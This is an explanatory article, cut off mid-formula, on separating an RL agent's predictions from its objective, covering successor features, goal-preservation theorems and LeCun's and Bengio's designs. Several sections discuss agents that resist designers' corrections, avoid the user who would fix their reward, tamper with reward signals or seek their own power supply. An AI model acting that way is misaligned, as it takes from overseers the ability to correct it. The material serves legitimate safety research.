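# Does separating learned dynamics from reward make an AI agent's goals more stable and easier to inspect?

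## How an agent can store what it predicts apart from what it wants

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. To do this well, an agent needs knowledge of how the world responds to its actions and a way to rank outcomes as better or worse. A separated agent stores its predictions about the world and its objective in different components. For example, a robot may have one neural network that predicts where its arm will end up and a short separate function that scores the arm's position. An undivided agent holds its knowledge and its objective in the same trained weights. Today's large language models are mostly of this kind.

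The difference matters when an AI system keeps learning after its release. Its knowledge should grow, but its objective should presumably stay the same, and its developers would like to check that objective before something goes wrong. In an undivided agent, any update to the knowledge may also change the objective, and nobody can identify which parameters encode it. If a separate component holds the objective, developers could freeze and inspect that component while the rest of the agent keeps learning.

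Several proposed architectures rest on some version of this hope. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes an agent with an "intrinsic cost" that training cannot alter. This cost measures immediate problems, such as damage to the agent or a breach of built-in constraints, while a separate, trainable critic predicts future costs. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) goes further and divides the agent into a part that reasons about means, a part that supplies moral guidance and a guard that enforces compliance. The stated aim is "structured interfaces rather than entangled objectives", though a full implementation is still in progress.

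### Terms from reinforcement learning

A state is a description of the situation, such as a robot's position in a building. An action is something the agent can do in that state. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. The dynamics of the environment are the probabilities that each action will lead to each possible next state. The agent also receives a reward, a number that scores the state or the step just taken.

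Most methods give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. This favours reaching a goal sooner. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the goal is worth 0.86 to an agent fifteen steps away and 0.84 to an agent seventeen steps away.

A value function estimates the total discounted reward to come. V(s) is the estimate for a state s, and Q(s, a) is the estimate for taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values can act without further deliberation by taking the action with the highest Q-value.

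Reward, the score for a single moment, is easy to confuse with value, the predicted total of future rewards. Value depends on the reward function, the dynamics and the agent's own future behaviour. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert, Tellex and Littman, 2017) describes the Q-function as a combination of the reward function and the order in which rewards arrive.

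### A planner with a dynamics model and a reward function

The most literal way to separate predictions from goals is to use a planner. Its learned dynamics model predicts what follows from a state and an action, and its reward function scores the predicted results. To choose an action, the planner runs the model forward from the present state, adds up the discounted rewards along each imagined path, and takes the first action of the path with the highest total.

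The agent's objective is stored in its reward function, so if someone edits that function, the next plan reflects the edit. The agent can adapt to changes in the world about as easily. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, point out that when a route is blocked or a state becomes more or less desirable, the agent's model typically changes only locally, and the rest of what it has learned still applies.

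In practice, the reward function is often learned too. In model-based reinforcement learning, as Murphy describes it, the agent first estimates both the dynamics and the rewards from experience, then plans with those estimates. A learned reward function changes with the data until someone freezes it. Planners also save time by ending their simulations early and using a learned value function to estimate the rest, which reintroduces a component that mixes reward and dynamics.

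### Successor representation and successor features

Planning is slow because the number of possible paths grows quickly with their length. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced a way to keep predictions apart from the objective that needs less computation. The agent stores a table M, called the successor representation, which contains no rewards. Each entry M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ for an agent that starts in state s and follows a given policy.

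The link to value takes one line of algebra. Write r for the list of rewards in each state and P for the table of probabilities of moving from one state to the next under the policy. The value of every state is then

V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + … = (I + γP + γ²P² + …) r = M r,

where I is the identity matrix. *Reward Bases* derives the successor representation by just this regrouping. The sum in brackets has a closed form, M = (I − γP)⁻¹, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also gives; it is the matrix version of the school formula 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x).

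Take a chain of three states. The agent moves from the first to the second and from the second to the third, after which the episode ends. Let γ = 0.9. Starting in the first state, the agent is there now (1 visit), in the second state one step later (0.9 after discounting) and in the third after two steps (0.81). Put a reward of 10 in the third state and none elsewhere, and then halve it:

| Starting state | Row of M | Value when the reward is 10 | Value when the reward is 5 |
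|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 8.1 | 4.05 |
| Second | 0, 1, 0.9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Third | 0, 0, 1 | 10 | 5 |

The first value falls from 8.1 to 4.05 because 0.81 × 5 has replaced 0.81 × 10. The agent has relearned nothing, and M is the same table as before. A change in the world has the opposite effect. If a new door leads straight from the first state to the third, the first row of M has to become (1, 0, 0.9), while the list of rewards can stay as it is. (Murphy and Carvalho and colleagues start counting visits one step later, so in their convention the first row of the original chain would read 0, 1, 0.9.)

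An agent can learn M from experience alone. Each time it moves from s to s′, it adjusts the row for s towards one visit to s plus γ times the row for s′. This is temporal difference learning, the standard method for learning values, applied to visits instead of rewards.

A table with a row and a column for every state is hopeless for a robot with a camera. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced states with features, a list of numbers φ that describes each state or transition. They assumed that a weighted sum of the features gives the reward:

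r = φ·w.

The list w holds the reward weights, one for each feature. The successor features ψ are the expected discounted sum of future features under a given policy, and the same regrouping as before yields

Q = ψ·w.

Here ψ stores the predictions and w stores the objective. Barreto and colleagues compare w to the changing taste of an animal that is sometimes thirsty and sometimes hungry. Suppose one feature counts water and another counts food. At a fork, the left path has successor features (3, 1) and the right path has (1, 2). A thirsty animal with weights (1, 0.2) values the left path at 3.2 and the right at 1.4. After it drinks, its weights change to (0.2, 1) and the values to 1.6 and 2.2, so it turns right even though its knowledge of the two paths has not changed.

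Barreto and colleagues note that assuming the reward is a weighted sum of features rules nothing out in principle, because one of the features could be the reward itself. But using the reward this way weakens the separation between what the agent predicts and what it wants, since a feature list built around a single reward is of little use for any other. In practice, designers either choose the features or have the agent learn them, and the agent usually learns the weights w as well, by fitting them to the rewards it observes.

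Barreto and colleagues argue from this decomposition that when either the dynamics or the reward changes, "only the relevant module must be relearned". They present this as a potential benefit and do not test it in that general form; their paper concentrates on cases in which only the reward changes. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) repeats the argument for both terms, and *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) relies on the half that concerns changing goals. The argument needs qualifying because M and ψ describe the future under a particular policy, and policies usually change when rewards do.

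### Policies that take the goal as an input

A goal-conditioned policy takes a state and a description of the goal, such as a target position, an image or a sentence, and returns an action. In the simplest version, training gives the agent a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal state and 0 otherwise. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that the goal state can then represent the whole reward function.

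The stored objective is then whatever is in the goal input. It is easy to inspect and hold constant because it is not stored in the weights. But everything that determines how the agent acts on that input, including its knowledge of the world, is in the weights.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved how much of that knowledge must be there. They considered agents that can pursue sequences of subgoals and either-or goals, such as a maintenance robot that must repair a machine or else find an engineer and report the fault. Their method presents the agent with many choices of this kind. Each choice shows which alternative the agent is more likely to achieve, and from enough choices one can calculate the probabilities of the environment's transitions. For a transition with true probability p, the error of the estimate is at most

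√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where n is the longest sequence of subgoals the agent can handle and δ measures how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. With p = 0.5, n = 51 and an optimal agent (δ = 0), the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. The theorem assumes a finite, fully observable environment with unchanging dynamics, and it does not cover agents that look only one step ahead.

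Within those limits, a capable goal-conditioned policy contains a dynamics model even if nobody built one into it. The separation is only partial, because the goal is stored separately but the predictions share weights with the skills for acting on them.

### Undivided agents

Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to output Q(s, a) directly. The reward helps set the target for each update during training. Once training ends, deleting the reward function would not change the agent's behavior.

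In the three-state chain, an agent that has learned only the values 8.1, 9 and 10 needs three passes to adjust when the reward drops to 5. Even if it applies each correction in full, the first pass corrects only the third state's value, the second pass corrects the second state's, and the third pass brings the first state's value to 4.05. Carvalho and colleagues point out more generally that a local change in the world affects stored values far away from it, so the agent needs much more learning to catch up.

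The agent's goal is also harder to read. A single value of 8.1 could come from a reward of 10 two steps ahead, a reward of 9 one step ahead or an immediate reward of 8.1. Someone who knew every value and the exact dynamics could solve for the rewards, but a large network provides only approximate values and no separate model of the dynamics.

A language model ends up in a similar condition through different training. It first learns to predict text, then developers adjust the same weights by reinforcement learning, with rewards that may come from a program that checks answers or from a second model trained on human judgements. The deployed model normally doesn't include the source of the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that systems deployed with frozen parameters are not explicitly optimizing such an objective, but that some researchers worry they may behave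 as if they were. The classification is imperfect because a user's instruction is also a goal supplied as an input, as in a goal-conditioned policy. Any standing tendencies the model acquired in training are still spread through its weights.

### Stored and effective objectives

The worry about frozen systems requires distinguishing an agent's stored objective from its effective objective, and this distinction also applies to separated agents. The stored objective is the reward function, weight vector or goal input that the designers can identify. The effective objective is the one that best explains what the agent does, including in new situations. An undivided agent may have an effective objective without a stored one.

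Researchers estimate an agent's effective objective by inverse reinforcement learning, which Richens and colleagues describe as inferring a goal from a policy and a model of the world. The inferred goal is rarely unique because, as Di Ventura and colleagues note, different reward functions can produce indistinguishable behaviour. In the chain, for example, the agent takes the same two steps whether the reward at the end is 5, 10 or 1,000.

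When an agent stores its objective separately from its predictions, that objective can still differ from the one its behaviour pursues. A goal-conditioned policy trained only with goals at the end of a corridor may run there even when its input specifies a different goal. A planner with a faulty dynamics model may consistently steer away from what its reward function favours. In both cases, an inspector who read the stored objective correctly would still mispredict what the agent does.

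The hope of freezing a goal and reading it rests on three claims, and evidence for one may barely support the others. The first is that the stored objective stays fixed while the agent keeps learning. For a reward function that programmers wrote by hand, this can be as simple as write-protecting a file, but learned reward weights keep changing until someone stops updating them. The second is that the agent keeps acting on the stored objective. Locking the reward weights w does not guarantee this, because the agent combines them with features and predictions that are still changing. The third is that a reader can tell what the stored objective means. A planner's reward function may be a few lines of legible code. A list of 500 reward weights over features learned by a network is just as open to inspection, but a person could study every number without learning what the agent is pursuing.

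## Theory: whether a planner would protect its own objective

A write-protected reward function stays fixed only until someone removes the protection, and a capable agent that can operate its own computer might remove it itself. Theorists have therefore asked whether a planner would choose to change its own objective. Under fairly strong assumptions, it would not, provided it judges the future in a particular way. But such a planner may also try to stop its developers from correcting a mistake in the objective.

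This literature usually uses the term "utility function". A utility function serves the same purpose as a reward function, but it can score the agent's whole history of actions and observations instead of a single state.

### Hibbard's proof

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued informally that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still pursues it. Hibbard (2012) proved a version of this in *Model-based Utility Functions*.

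In Hibbard's model the agent makes two choices at every step: an action a′ and the policy π′ that will make the next choice. It can therefore replace itself with a successor that pursues a different goal. The value of policy π after a history h is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′),

where the last term averages over the observations that may follow the action. The same utility function u scores every later step, whichever successor is in charge by then.

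The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent replaces the best policy, π*, with a different policy because the change has a strictly higher value. Then after at least one possible observation, the new policy must be worth strictly more than π*. But by definition π* already picks the action and successor with the highest value after every history, so no policy can be worth more. Hibbard assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment cannot read or rewrite the agent's program, and that the agent changes policy only for a strict gain. The last assumption is important because it settles every tie in favour of keeping the current policy.

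Hibbard argues that an agent that declines all such changes can still learn, because it evaluates goals and predictions differently. It judges a new goal by using its current predictions and utility function to assess what would happen if it adopted that goal. It improves its predictions by checking how well they fit past events. Its knowledge can therefore grow while its goal stays the same, as advocates of separated agents hope.

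Hibbard was mainly concerned with a different failure, in which an agent uses a "delusion box", a device imagined by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, to alter its own observations. An agent that scores its observations would use the box to produce whichever ones score best. Hibbard proposed that the agent first infer a model of the environment and then compute utility from the model's state. In one of his examples, the agent observes a true-or-false variable that can change every fourth step, and it scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable's current value. An agent that doesn't alter its observations is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it alters them, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it does not use the box.

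This solution makes the goal depend on something the agent has yet to learn. For example, a designer might specify a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must then match "John Smith" and "healthy" to something in its learned model. Hibbard acknowledges that the agent may fail to find a match, and that the match may change as it keeps learning. If the match changes, the agent would act on a different interpretation of the same written specification.

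### Three ways to judge a change of goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when designers overlook the possibility that an agent could modify itself. Its running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that resets its utility function to a constant 1, so it gets the highest possible score whatever happens on the board.

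Whether the agent uses the bug depends on whether it scores the future by its current utility function or by the one it will have then. It also depends on whether the agent expects its later moves to follow its current policy or the policy it will have after the change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues use these two distinctions to define three types of agent.

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that the agent earns 0.5 per move by the original standard when it tries to win. After a reset, it would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 per move by that standard, starting with the next move.

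| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Current | Future | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent resets its goal because this gives it a constant score of 1, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, the highest total any plan can reach. In the worst case, its only remaining goal is to survive so that it can keep collecting the score. Everitt, Filan and colleagues see this incentive to reset the goal in agents built to optimise the utility of each moment, as in standard reinforcement learning.

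The ignorant agent is indifferent between the two options because it wrongly expects to go on playing well after the reset. It has no incentive to change its goal, but may accidentally change it or damage its own circuitry. Designers who assume that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself will typically build this type.

Only the realistic agent declines to change its goal. It predicts that its successor would play badly, and it values the lost games by its current goal, at 0.5 for the current move plus 0.9 for everything after it. The theorem applies to every optimal realistic policy, however the agent breaks ties. Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy keeps its goal, and Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents.

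"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless "if and only if" the agent anticipates the effects of a change and judges the future by its current utility function. The paper proves the "if" for agents that plan perfectly. It bases the "only if" on the failures of the other two agent types it studies, so that part may not hold for every possible design. The theorem also doesn't rule out manipulation of the rest of the world. A realistic chess agent, the type that meets both conditions, keeps its utility function but might still tamper with the chessboard program to make it report wins.

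Everitt, Filan and colleagues also list some unwelcome consequences. If the designers specified the original goal badly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they intended the goal to improve as the agent learns about human preferences, the agent will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning them. It may also have an incentive to stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected utility.

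### Rocks, diamonds and the cost of a stable goal

Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to accept correction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of how corrigibility conflicts with goal preservation. An agent tampers with its reward when it interferes with the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task. It can rewrite the reward function or falsify the function's inputs.

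The example is a gridworld, a board on which an agent moves from square to square. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

R = Θ(diamond) × diamonds in the goal area + Θ(rock) × rocks in the goal area.

Each Θ is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially favours rocks. One square holds a user, and when the agent steps on it the user corrects the parameters to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Two other squares are switches, each of which flips the sign of its matching parameter when the agent steps on it.

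A standard reinforcement learning agent expects to receive the reward given by whatever reward function is in place at the time. Its best plan is therefore to set both reward parameters to +1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks on the board, this yields a reward of 3 per step, compared with 2 for collecting only the rocks under the faulty function and 1 for collecting only the diamond under the correct one.

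The first remedy is current reward function optimisation, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs. At time k, the agent scores all future states with its current reward function, replacing the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) with the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). The agent then gains nothing directly by flipping a switch that alters its reward function, because it doesn't use the altered function when choosing its actions at time k.

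The agent may still care about the switches because its later actions will follow whatever function is in place by then. An agent that takes this into account behaves very differently from one that ignores it. Two designs that learn the goal from the user also behave very differently from each other.

| Design | How it scores a plan | What it does on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | By the function in place at each later step | Sets both parameters to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
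| Current function, foreseeing changes | By today's function, expecting later actions to follow later functions | Avoids the user and the switches, and gathers rocks |
| Current function, ignoring changes | By today's function, as if it would always act on it | Neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and gathers diamonds |
| Direct learning | By its best estimate of what the user intends | Visits the user as soon as possible, then pursues the goal it has learned |
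| Counterfactual | By the function the user would have installed had the agent followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts that this function rewards diamonds, and gathers them |

The second agent in the table corresponds to the realistic agent of 2016. Its objective is very stable, so it spends the whole episode on the wrong task. The third agent accepts correction because it makes a false assumption about its own future. Accepting correction can waste work, since the agent may push rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then have to push them out again. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

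Direct learning and the counterfactual design avoid some of this wasted effort, since the agent can plan for a correction before it arrives, but they have other weaknesses. A direct learner needs an accurate account of how the user's behaviour reflects the user's wishes. The designers have to supply it, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot check the account. If the account is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative, or it might pursue information too hard, for example by interrogating the user. A counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest a combination in which the agent learns the goal but disregards possible changes to the learning process, so that it has no reason to stop people from switching that process off.

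All these results depend on assumptions that could fail in practice. For current reward function optimisation, the main assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the reward function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

If an agent keeps learning and its reward function depends on its internal beliefs, retraining the predictive model can change which behaviour the function rewards most. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to keep its predictive model as it is. Protecting the goal would then interfere with learning about the world, the opposite of what separation was supposed to achieve.

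### Choices and training updates

These theorems concern what an agent chooses to do, but most changes to a present-day agent come from a training algorithm that adjusts its weights, and the agent does not choose those adjustments. Everitt, Filan and colleagues state that ordinary Q-learning does not count as self-modification in their framework, because they treat the entire learning procedure as one fixed policy that maps histories to actions. Under that definition, a Q-learning agent's preferences could change completely without any self-modification.

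A warehouse robot might plan with a learned reward function, scoring every plan with the current function and never picking one that would change it. If its developers fit the function to new data overnight, the robot will pursue a slightly different goal the next day. This doesn't contradict any theorem, because the robot didn't choose the update. It could have resisted only through its actions, for instance by influencing which data the developers collected, and the 2021 analysis does cover that kind of tampering.

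The proofs also start from an agent that already optimises a known utility function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues set aside the possibility that training produces a model whose goal differs from the one its designers specified. The theorems therefore support the first claim, that the stored objective stays fixed, only in the sense that a planner of the right type has no incentive to change it. Developers still have to stop training from changing it, for example by freezing the component that stores it.

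### LeCun's hard-wired cost

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, would settle this question through the agent's design. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent with a fixed intrinsic cost and a trainable critic. In passages collected by Byrnes (2023) in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, LeCun says the cost is fixed to prevent behavioural collapse or "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors", and he also rules out changes to it from outside. He suggests that the cost could include something like pain and hunger, a drive to stand up and walk, curiosity, and pleasure in human company.

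LeCun's lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) describe an agent that would use a world model, his name for the dynamics model, to search for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost across its objectives. A task objective measures how far the outcome is from the goal, while immutable guardrail objectives penalise unsafe states. The guardrails apply to every predicted state along the way, so an agent planning a trip from New York to Paris would be penalised for a dangerous taxi ride even if it arrived. How firmly this rules out such a ride depends on the size of the penalties. LeCun notes that the procedure is the same as model predictive control, an established engineering method, and presents the approach as safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

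This design covers a case the theorems leave out, because a module that no training algorithm can modify is safe from the nightly updates that changed the warehouse robot's goal. But it also makes the correction problem worse, since developers cannot repair a bad cost function if outside modification is impossible. The only remaining way to change the agent's goal is through the configurator, a component that adjusts the other modules for the task at hand. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an essay on the 2022 paper, LeCun suggests that the configurator might only set the relative weights of a few built-in drives, which would make the agent easier to control and predict. Those weights could still change while the drives stayed fixed, so, as one commenter on the essay observes, the agent would not necessarily have the same cost function over time.

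### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, accepts that a cost module of this kind could exist but objects that nobody knows what to put in it. Some of the drives LeCun lists could work against human control. A robot that dislikes a low battery, and realizes that people might not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. Curiosity raises a similar problem, but Byrnes thinks the agent may not work at all without a curiosity drive.

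The friendly drives are harder to write down. Byrnes proposes having people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy or in pain. A neural network learns to reproduce the ratings, and the developers then freeze it and install it in the cost module. This fixes the objective to whatever the network computes, including on scenes that no rater saw. An agent that could edit films might effectively search for the network's mistakes, find that certain odd textures produce an extremely high score, and try to watch them on a loop.

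Byrnes's second problem is that the critic can be wrong about unfamiliar situations. Like other planners that end their simulations early, the agent relies on a learned estimate of future costs, and the critic that supplies it has learned only from situations the agent has already met. When the agent considers something new, such as an invention, the critic may wrongly predict a very low cost, and a planner that searches for low-cost plans will tend to select the plans with those errors. The agent would then pursue whatever the critic rated as low-cost, even though its stored objective had not changed.

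This argument is strongest for agents that plan far ahead in unfamiliar situations. A robot that stacks shelves can compute the fixed costs over most of its plan, so it needs the critic less. Byrnes offers no experiment, only a thought experiment about a film-editing robot more capable than any system LeCun has built. But he is right that the 2022 paper gives no specific cost function and no argument that one would produce a kind or controllable agent.

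A commenter objected that the cost module would read the world model's latent variables, the internal numbers in which the model describes a situation, rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that this might ease the first problem but would make labelling harder, since people would have to rate states they could not interpret. He also asked how an immutable module could read variables that keep changing as the world model learns, which bears on the question of what reward weights mean. A commenter on the earlier essay had similarly asked how anyone could "reliably point to anything" in a shifting world model.

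A commenter replying to Byrnes treats immutability as a matter of degree. The world model could learn slowly enough for the cost module, the other components and the people in charge to adjust. The commenter suggests that the world model's higher levels might hardly change within a given version of the agent, or even over five years. That might well keep the objective's meaning stable, but it would give up much of the continual learning that motivated the separation. The same commenter developed further changes to the architecture in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*.

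### The case for LeCun's design

The separation still has some value, as Byrnes acknowledges. In the discussion under his essay, he writes that even if the world model and the critic are each a mess of a trillion numbers, "it still matters that there are two data structures". Developers know where each one is, what it does and how training updates it, which gives them more options for intervening.

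*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that this kind of planner has an explicit reason for each action, because it predicted that the action would lead to a particular low-cost state. If people can decode the predicted states, which is a demanding condition, they can check a plan for catastrophes before the agent carries it out. The essay adds that if developers train all the modules together, the world model or the configurator may learn hidden policies, which would make the modules' labels misleading.

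LeCun has not softened his position. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports on an interview from October 2026. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. In Seoul later that month, he said that better architecture and safety engineering could control such risks, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). He may be right about the sandboxes, but although better containment limits the damage an agent can do, it doesn't settle what the agent's cost module should contain.

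A working system would be better evidence than either side's arguments. LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is building world models. It reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026), but has shared little about its progress. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a September TechCrunch article, describes it as a leading example of secrecy in the field. Outsiders must therefore still judge the cost module mainly from the 2022 paper and the 2024 slides.

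### A predictor without a goal

Yoshua Bengio proposes leaving the objective out of the AI system. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal organisation, to develop Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) describes the aim as a system built to be honest, which can serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. It could estimate the probability that another agent's planned action will cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high.

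The goal-preservation theorems would not apply to a pure predictor, since it has no utility function to protect and chooses no actions. Developers would have to keep it that way. Hibbard recounts Ring and Orseau's argument that an agent which acts in order to make correct predictions would use the delusion box, a device for altering its own observations, because falsified observations are easy to predict. A system that only reports probabilities could not do this, but one that can influence what it later has to predict might be able to.

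LeCun's argument against systems that only predict is older than LawZero and was directed at language models, not at LawZero's approach. In the 2024 slides, LeCun reasons that if each word-like unit of text has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n units is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is about 37 percent when e = 0.001 and n = 1,000. LeCun concludes that such models cannot be controlled without a major redesign, and that a useful assistant must plan its actions to fulfil an objective.

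The calculation assumes that a model never recovers from an error, and it looks weaker now that AI can prove mathematical theorems, as LeCun acknowledged in Seoul. It is also a weak objection to a system that outputs a single probability. His point about planning is more serious for Bengio, because a predictor cannot clear a table or book a flight. Someone who wants those things done will connect the predictor to an agent, and that agent will have an objective. The guardrail would also need an objective of a sort, since people would have to define what counts as harm and decide how much risk to accept.

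## Theory: why learned predictions still depend on the reward

Even if developers fully protect an agent's reward weights w, the agent still has to combine them with its predictions. If those predictions are successor features ψ, the agent learned them while following a policy that depended on some reward. That old reward can therefore keep influencing the agent's choices after developers replace it.

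The recursive form of ψ shows where the reward enters:

ψ(s, a) = φ + γ ψ(s′, π(s′)),

averaged over the possible next states s′. The term φ describes the present step, and π(s′) is the action the policy will take next. The agent picks that action by maximising ψ·w, so a change in w can change π, and a change in π changes what ψ ought to be. A one-step dynamics model contains no term for the policy, because it predicts only where an action leads and leaves the later actions to the planner.

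### An agent that misses the best exit

In a small example maze, going left from the start leads to a junction with two exits, T1 and T2, and going right leads straight to a third exit, T3. Each exit has its own feature, which equals 1 when the agent leaves that way. Without discounting, ψ lists the probability that the agent leaves by each exit.

Developers train the agent on w = (10, 0, 5). It learns to go left and leave by T1, so ψ(left) = (1, 0, 0) and ψ(right) = (0, 0, 1). They then change w without retraining the agent.

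| Reward weights w | Computed value of left | Computed value of right | What the agent collects | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 5) | 10 | 5 | 10 at T1 | 10 |
| (2, 0, 5) | 2 | 5 | 5 at T3 | 5 |
| (0, 20, 5) | 0 | 5 | 5 at T3 | 20 |

When the reward at T1 drops to 2, the agent immediately switches to the right, which is the flexibility that separating dynamics from reward was meant to provide. But when the reward at T2 becomes 20, the agent also goes right and misses that reward.

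The agent's weights are correct, and ψ(left) = (1, 0, 0) accurately records where it used to end up after turning left, but it would no longer end up there. If someone placed the agent at the junction, it would compare the two exits under the new weights and take T2, provided it had tried both during training. At the start of the maze, however, it relies on an outdated prediction of its own behaviour. A planner with a one-step model would trace all three routes and find the reward of 20.

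Lehnert and colleagues constructed a similar counterexample, in which a new reward changes the best action in one state, which changes the successor features of the state before it. They concluded that an agent facing a new task can use its old ψ only as a starting point for further learning.

In their experiments on a 10-by-10 grid, when the goal moved by one cell, the best policy hardly changed and keeping the old ψ helped a great deal. When the goal moved between the four corners, the agent still did well if it returned to random exploration each time the goal moved. It averaged 34.5 steps per episode, against 99.5 for a similar agent that learned Q-values directly. But in a run where the agent always took 30 percent of its actions at random, it learned the route to the first goal and never adapted to the others. It hit the 200-step limit on each new goal and succeeded again only when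 a goal like the first one came back.

### Storing several policies

As a remedy, Barreto and colleagues propose storing the successor features of several policies. For a new w, the agent computes ψ·w for every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. They call this generalized policy improvement.

Suppose the maze agent has also trained on w = (0, 10, 5), for which the best plan is to go left and leave by T2. Under this second policy, ψ(left) = (0, 1, 0). When the weights change to (0, 20, 5), going left is worth 0 under the T1 policy and 20 under the T2 policy, while going right is worth 5 under both. The agent goes left, takes T2 and collects the 20.

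Barreto and colleagues proved that, in general, if every stored estimate of Q is within ε of the true value, this method produces a policy whose value in any state is at least that of the best stored policy, minus 2ε/(1 − γ). With exact estimates, the new policy is never worse than any stored policy, and it can be better than all of them when different policies are best in different states.

This guarantee compares the agent with its stored policies, which may all be poor. A second theorem compares it with the best possible policy for the new weights. The agent's shortfall is at most

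(2 / (1 − γ)) × (φₘₐₓ × distance + ε),

where φₘₐₓ is the largest size of the feature vector and "distance" is how far the new weights lie from the nearest weights the agent has trained on. The bound can be very loose. In the maze with γ = 0.9, the nearest trained weights are (0, 10, 5), at a distance of 10, so the theorem allows a shortfall of 200. The actual shortfall is zero. Still, the theorem identifies what the agent's performance depends on, namely whether it has trained on a similar reward before.

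The method also worked well in Barreto and colleagues' tests. In one, an agent moved through four rooms across 250 tasks, collecting objects whose values changed every 20,000 steps. Its average return was more than twice that of another method that reuses old policies, which got roughly twice the return of ordinary Q-learning. In another test, a simulated robot arm trained to reach four target positions also got better at reaching eight others.

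But the agent's competence now depends on which rewards it has trained on. Two maze agents could have the same features and the same current weights, (0, 20, 5), yet one would collect 20 and the other 5 because only the first had ever trained on a reward that favoured T2. Comparing their stored objectives would not reveal this difference.

Storing a separate ψ for every task also takes memory. A later method, universal successor features, replaces them with a single network ψ(s, a, w) that takes the weights w as input. In the maze, a well-trained network would output (1, 0, 0) for left when w favours T1 over T2, and (0, 1, 0) when w favours T2. This corrects the mistake by making the predictions an explicit function of the goal.

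### Forward-backward representations

All these methods need features φ that someone has chosen or the agent has already learned. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed that requirement with the forward-backward representation, which later researchers have used to control simulated humanoid robots. The agent learns two functions from experience without observing any reward. The forward function F takes a state, an action and a task vector z, a list of d numbers that stands for a goal. The backward function B takes a state and an action that the agent might reach later. Together they approximate the expected discounted visits under a policy π_z:

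M(s, a, s′, a′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′),

where ρ is the share of the training data that falls on the pair (s′, a′).

Once someone specifies a reward r, the agent computes

z = E[B r],

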